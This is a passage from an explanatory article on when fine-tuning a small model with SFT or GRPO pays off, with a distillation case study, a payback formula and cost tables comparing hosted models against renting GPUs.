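Much of the saving in these cases comes from replacing a large model with a small one, and SFT can do that too. Method Financial, a company that collects data about people's debts, is a production example. According to *How we scaled 500m AI agents in production with 2 engineers* (Ali and Corbitt, 2025), the company used GPT-4 to extract figures such as the amount needed to pay off a car loan. The first month in production cost $70,000.

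Method could accept errors in about 9% of the extracted figures, because later checks would catch many of them, but it needed each answer within 200 milliseconds. GPT-4o made errors in about 11% of cases and took about a second. The reasoning model o3-mini made errors in 4% but took about five seconds. It also cost slightly more per task than GPT-4o, despite a lower price per token, because it generated more tokens.

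The company ran o3-mini on inputs it had already collected in production and used the outputs to train Llama 3.1 8B with SFT. The small model made fewer errors than GPT-4o, though slightly more than o3-mini, and comfortably met the cost target. Ali and Corbitt don't give its final latency, but say that its small size made the speed requirement much easier to meet. Corbitt's company did the training, so this is again a supplier's account. Still, a team with a good teacher model and plenty of real inputs may not need GRPO to make these savings.

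SFT can also teach short answers if the examples are short. For agents, a trainer can use only the successful runs with the fewest turns as examples. But in ordinary SFT the model learns whatever habits the examples contain, and Lasbordes and colleagues' agent still took more than eight turns after imitating its teacher. GRPO has an advantage when the most efficient way to do the task is unknown, because the policy can find it during training.

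Databricks also used SFT to combine two specialist agents into one. Making more attempts in parallel raised this agent's score from 69.1 to 75.3 on the kinds of search it had trained on, but only from 59.4 to 59.6 on unfamiliar kinds. *KARL*, which was trained with reinforcement learning, continued to improve on the unfamiliar kinds. An owner who plans to use extra attempts to raise accuracy may therefore get more from reinforcement learning.

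### When the savings repay the training

The shop can estimate how many months it will take to recover its investment:

$$m = \frac{F}{V c - R - M}$$

where $F$ is the one-off cost of training, $V$ the number of requests per month, $c$ the cost of each request with a hosted model, $R$ the monthly rent for GPUs and $M$ the monthly cost of maintenance. If the denominator is zero or negative, the investment never pays for itself.

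Suppose the shop needs a week of an engineer's time at $5,000 and, like OpenPipe, runs 15 training jobs at $80 each. Judging adds $32 per job, so $F$ is $6,680. Monitoring and repairs take another $1,000 of labor a month. Tunguz's *Intelligence Per Dollar* gives a spot-market price of $4.50 an hour for a B200 GPU, or $3,240 for a 30-day month. Spot providers can take a GPU back at short notice, so a dependable one would probably cost more.

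If each request takes 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, it costs 0.9 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.042 cents with GPT-4o-mini. The shop's monthly bills would then be:

| Requests per month | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $900 | $42 | $4,240 |
| 1 million | $9,000 | $420 | $4,240 |
| 10 million | $90,000 | $4,200 | $4,240 |
| 20 million | $180,000 | $8,400 | $7,480 |

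The last row assumes that the shop needs a second GPU. The shop's own model becomes cheaper to run than Claude at about 470,000 requests a month, and at a million the savings cover the training cost in about six weeks. It becomes cheaper to run than GPT-4o-mini only at about 10 million requests a month, counting rent and maintenance, and even at 20 million the savings take seven months to cover the training cost. A small shop has no financial reason to train a model if GPT-4o-mini's replies are good enough.

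The threshold is so high because of idle time. At 100,000 requests a month, one arrives every 26 seconds on average, so the GPU is idle most of the time. ART-E's cost of $0.80 per 1,000 searches also assumes a busy GPU. To reach it, a GPU at $4.50 an hour would have to handle more than 5,600 searches an hour. A company with 1,000 searches a day would pay $108 a day to keep that GPU running, compared with $55 for o3 and $8 for o4-mini.

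If replies can wait, the shop can reduce this waste by collecting requests and renting the GPU for two hours a day, which lowers the rent to $270 a month and the break-even volume against Claude to about 140,000 requests. It can also run several tasks on one GPU, with a LoRA adapter for each. If it used a hosting company that runs adapters and charges by the token, it would not pay for idle time, but the price would include the company's margin.

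The price of a hosted model can also fall after the shop has paid for training. If Claude's price halved, the shop would need about 940,000 requests a month instead of 470,000 to cover its running costs, and the payback time at a million requests a month would increase from six weeks to more than two years.

The formula leaves out the value of better answers, which may exceed the savings on tokens. Suppose a bad reply takes an employee five minutes to fix, at a cost of $2.50. If GRPO costs the shop $4,000 more than SFT and both models run on the same GPU, GRPO must prevent 1,600 bad replies to break even. If it prevents a bad reply in one of every hundred requests, it breaks even after 160,000 requests, or about five days at a million requests a month.
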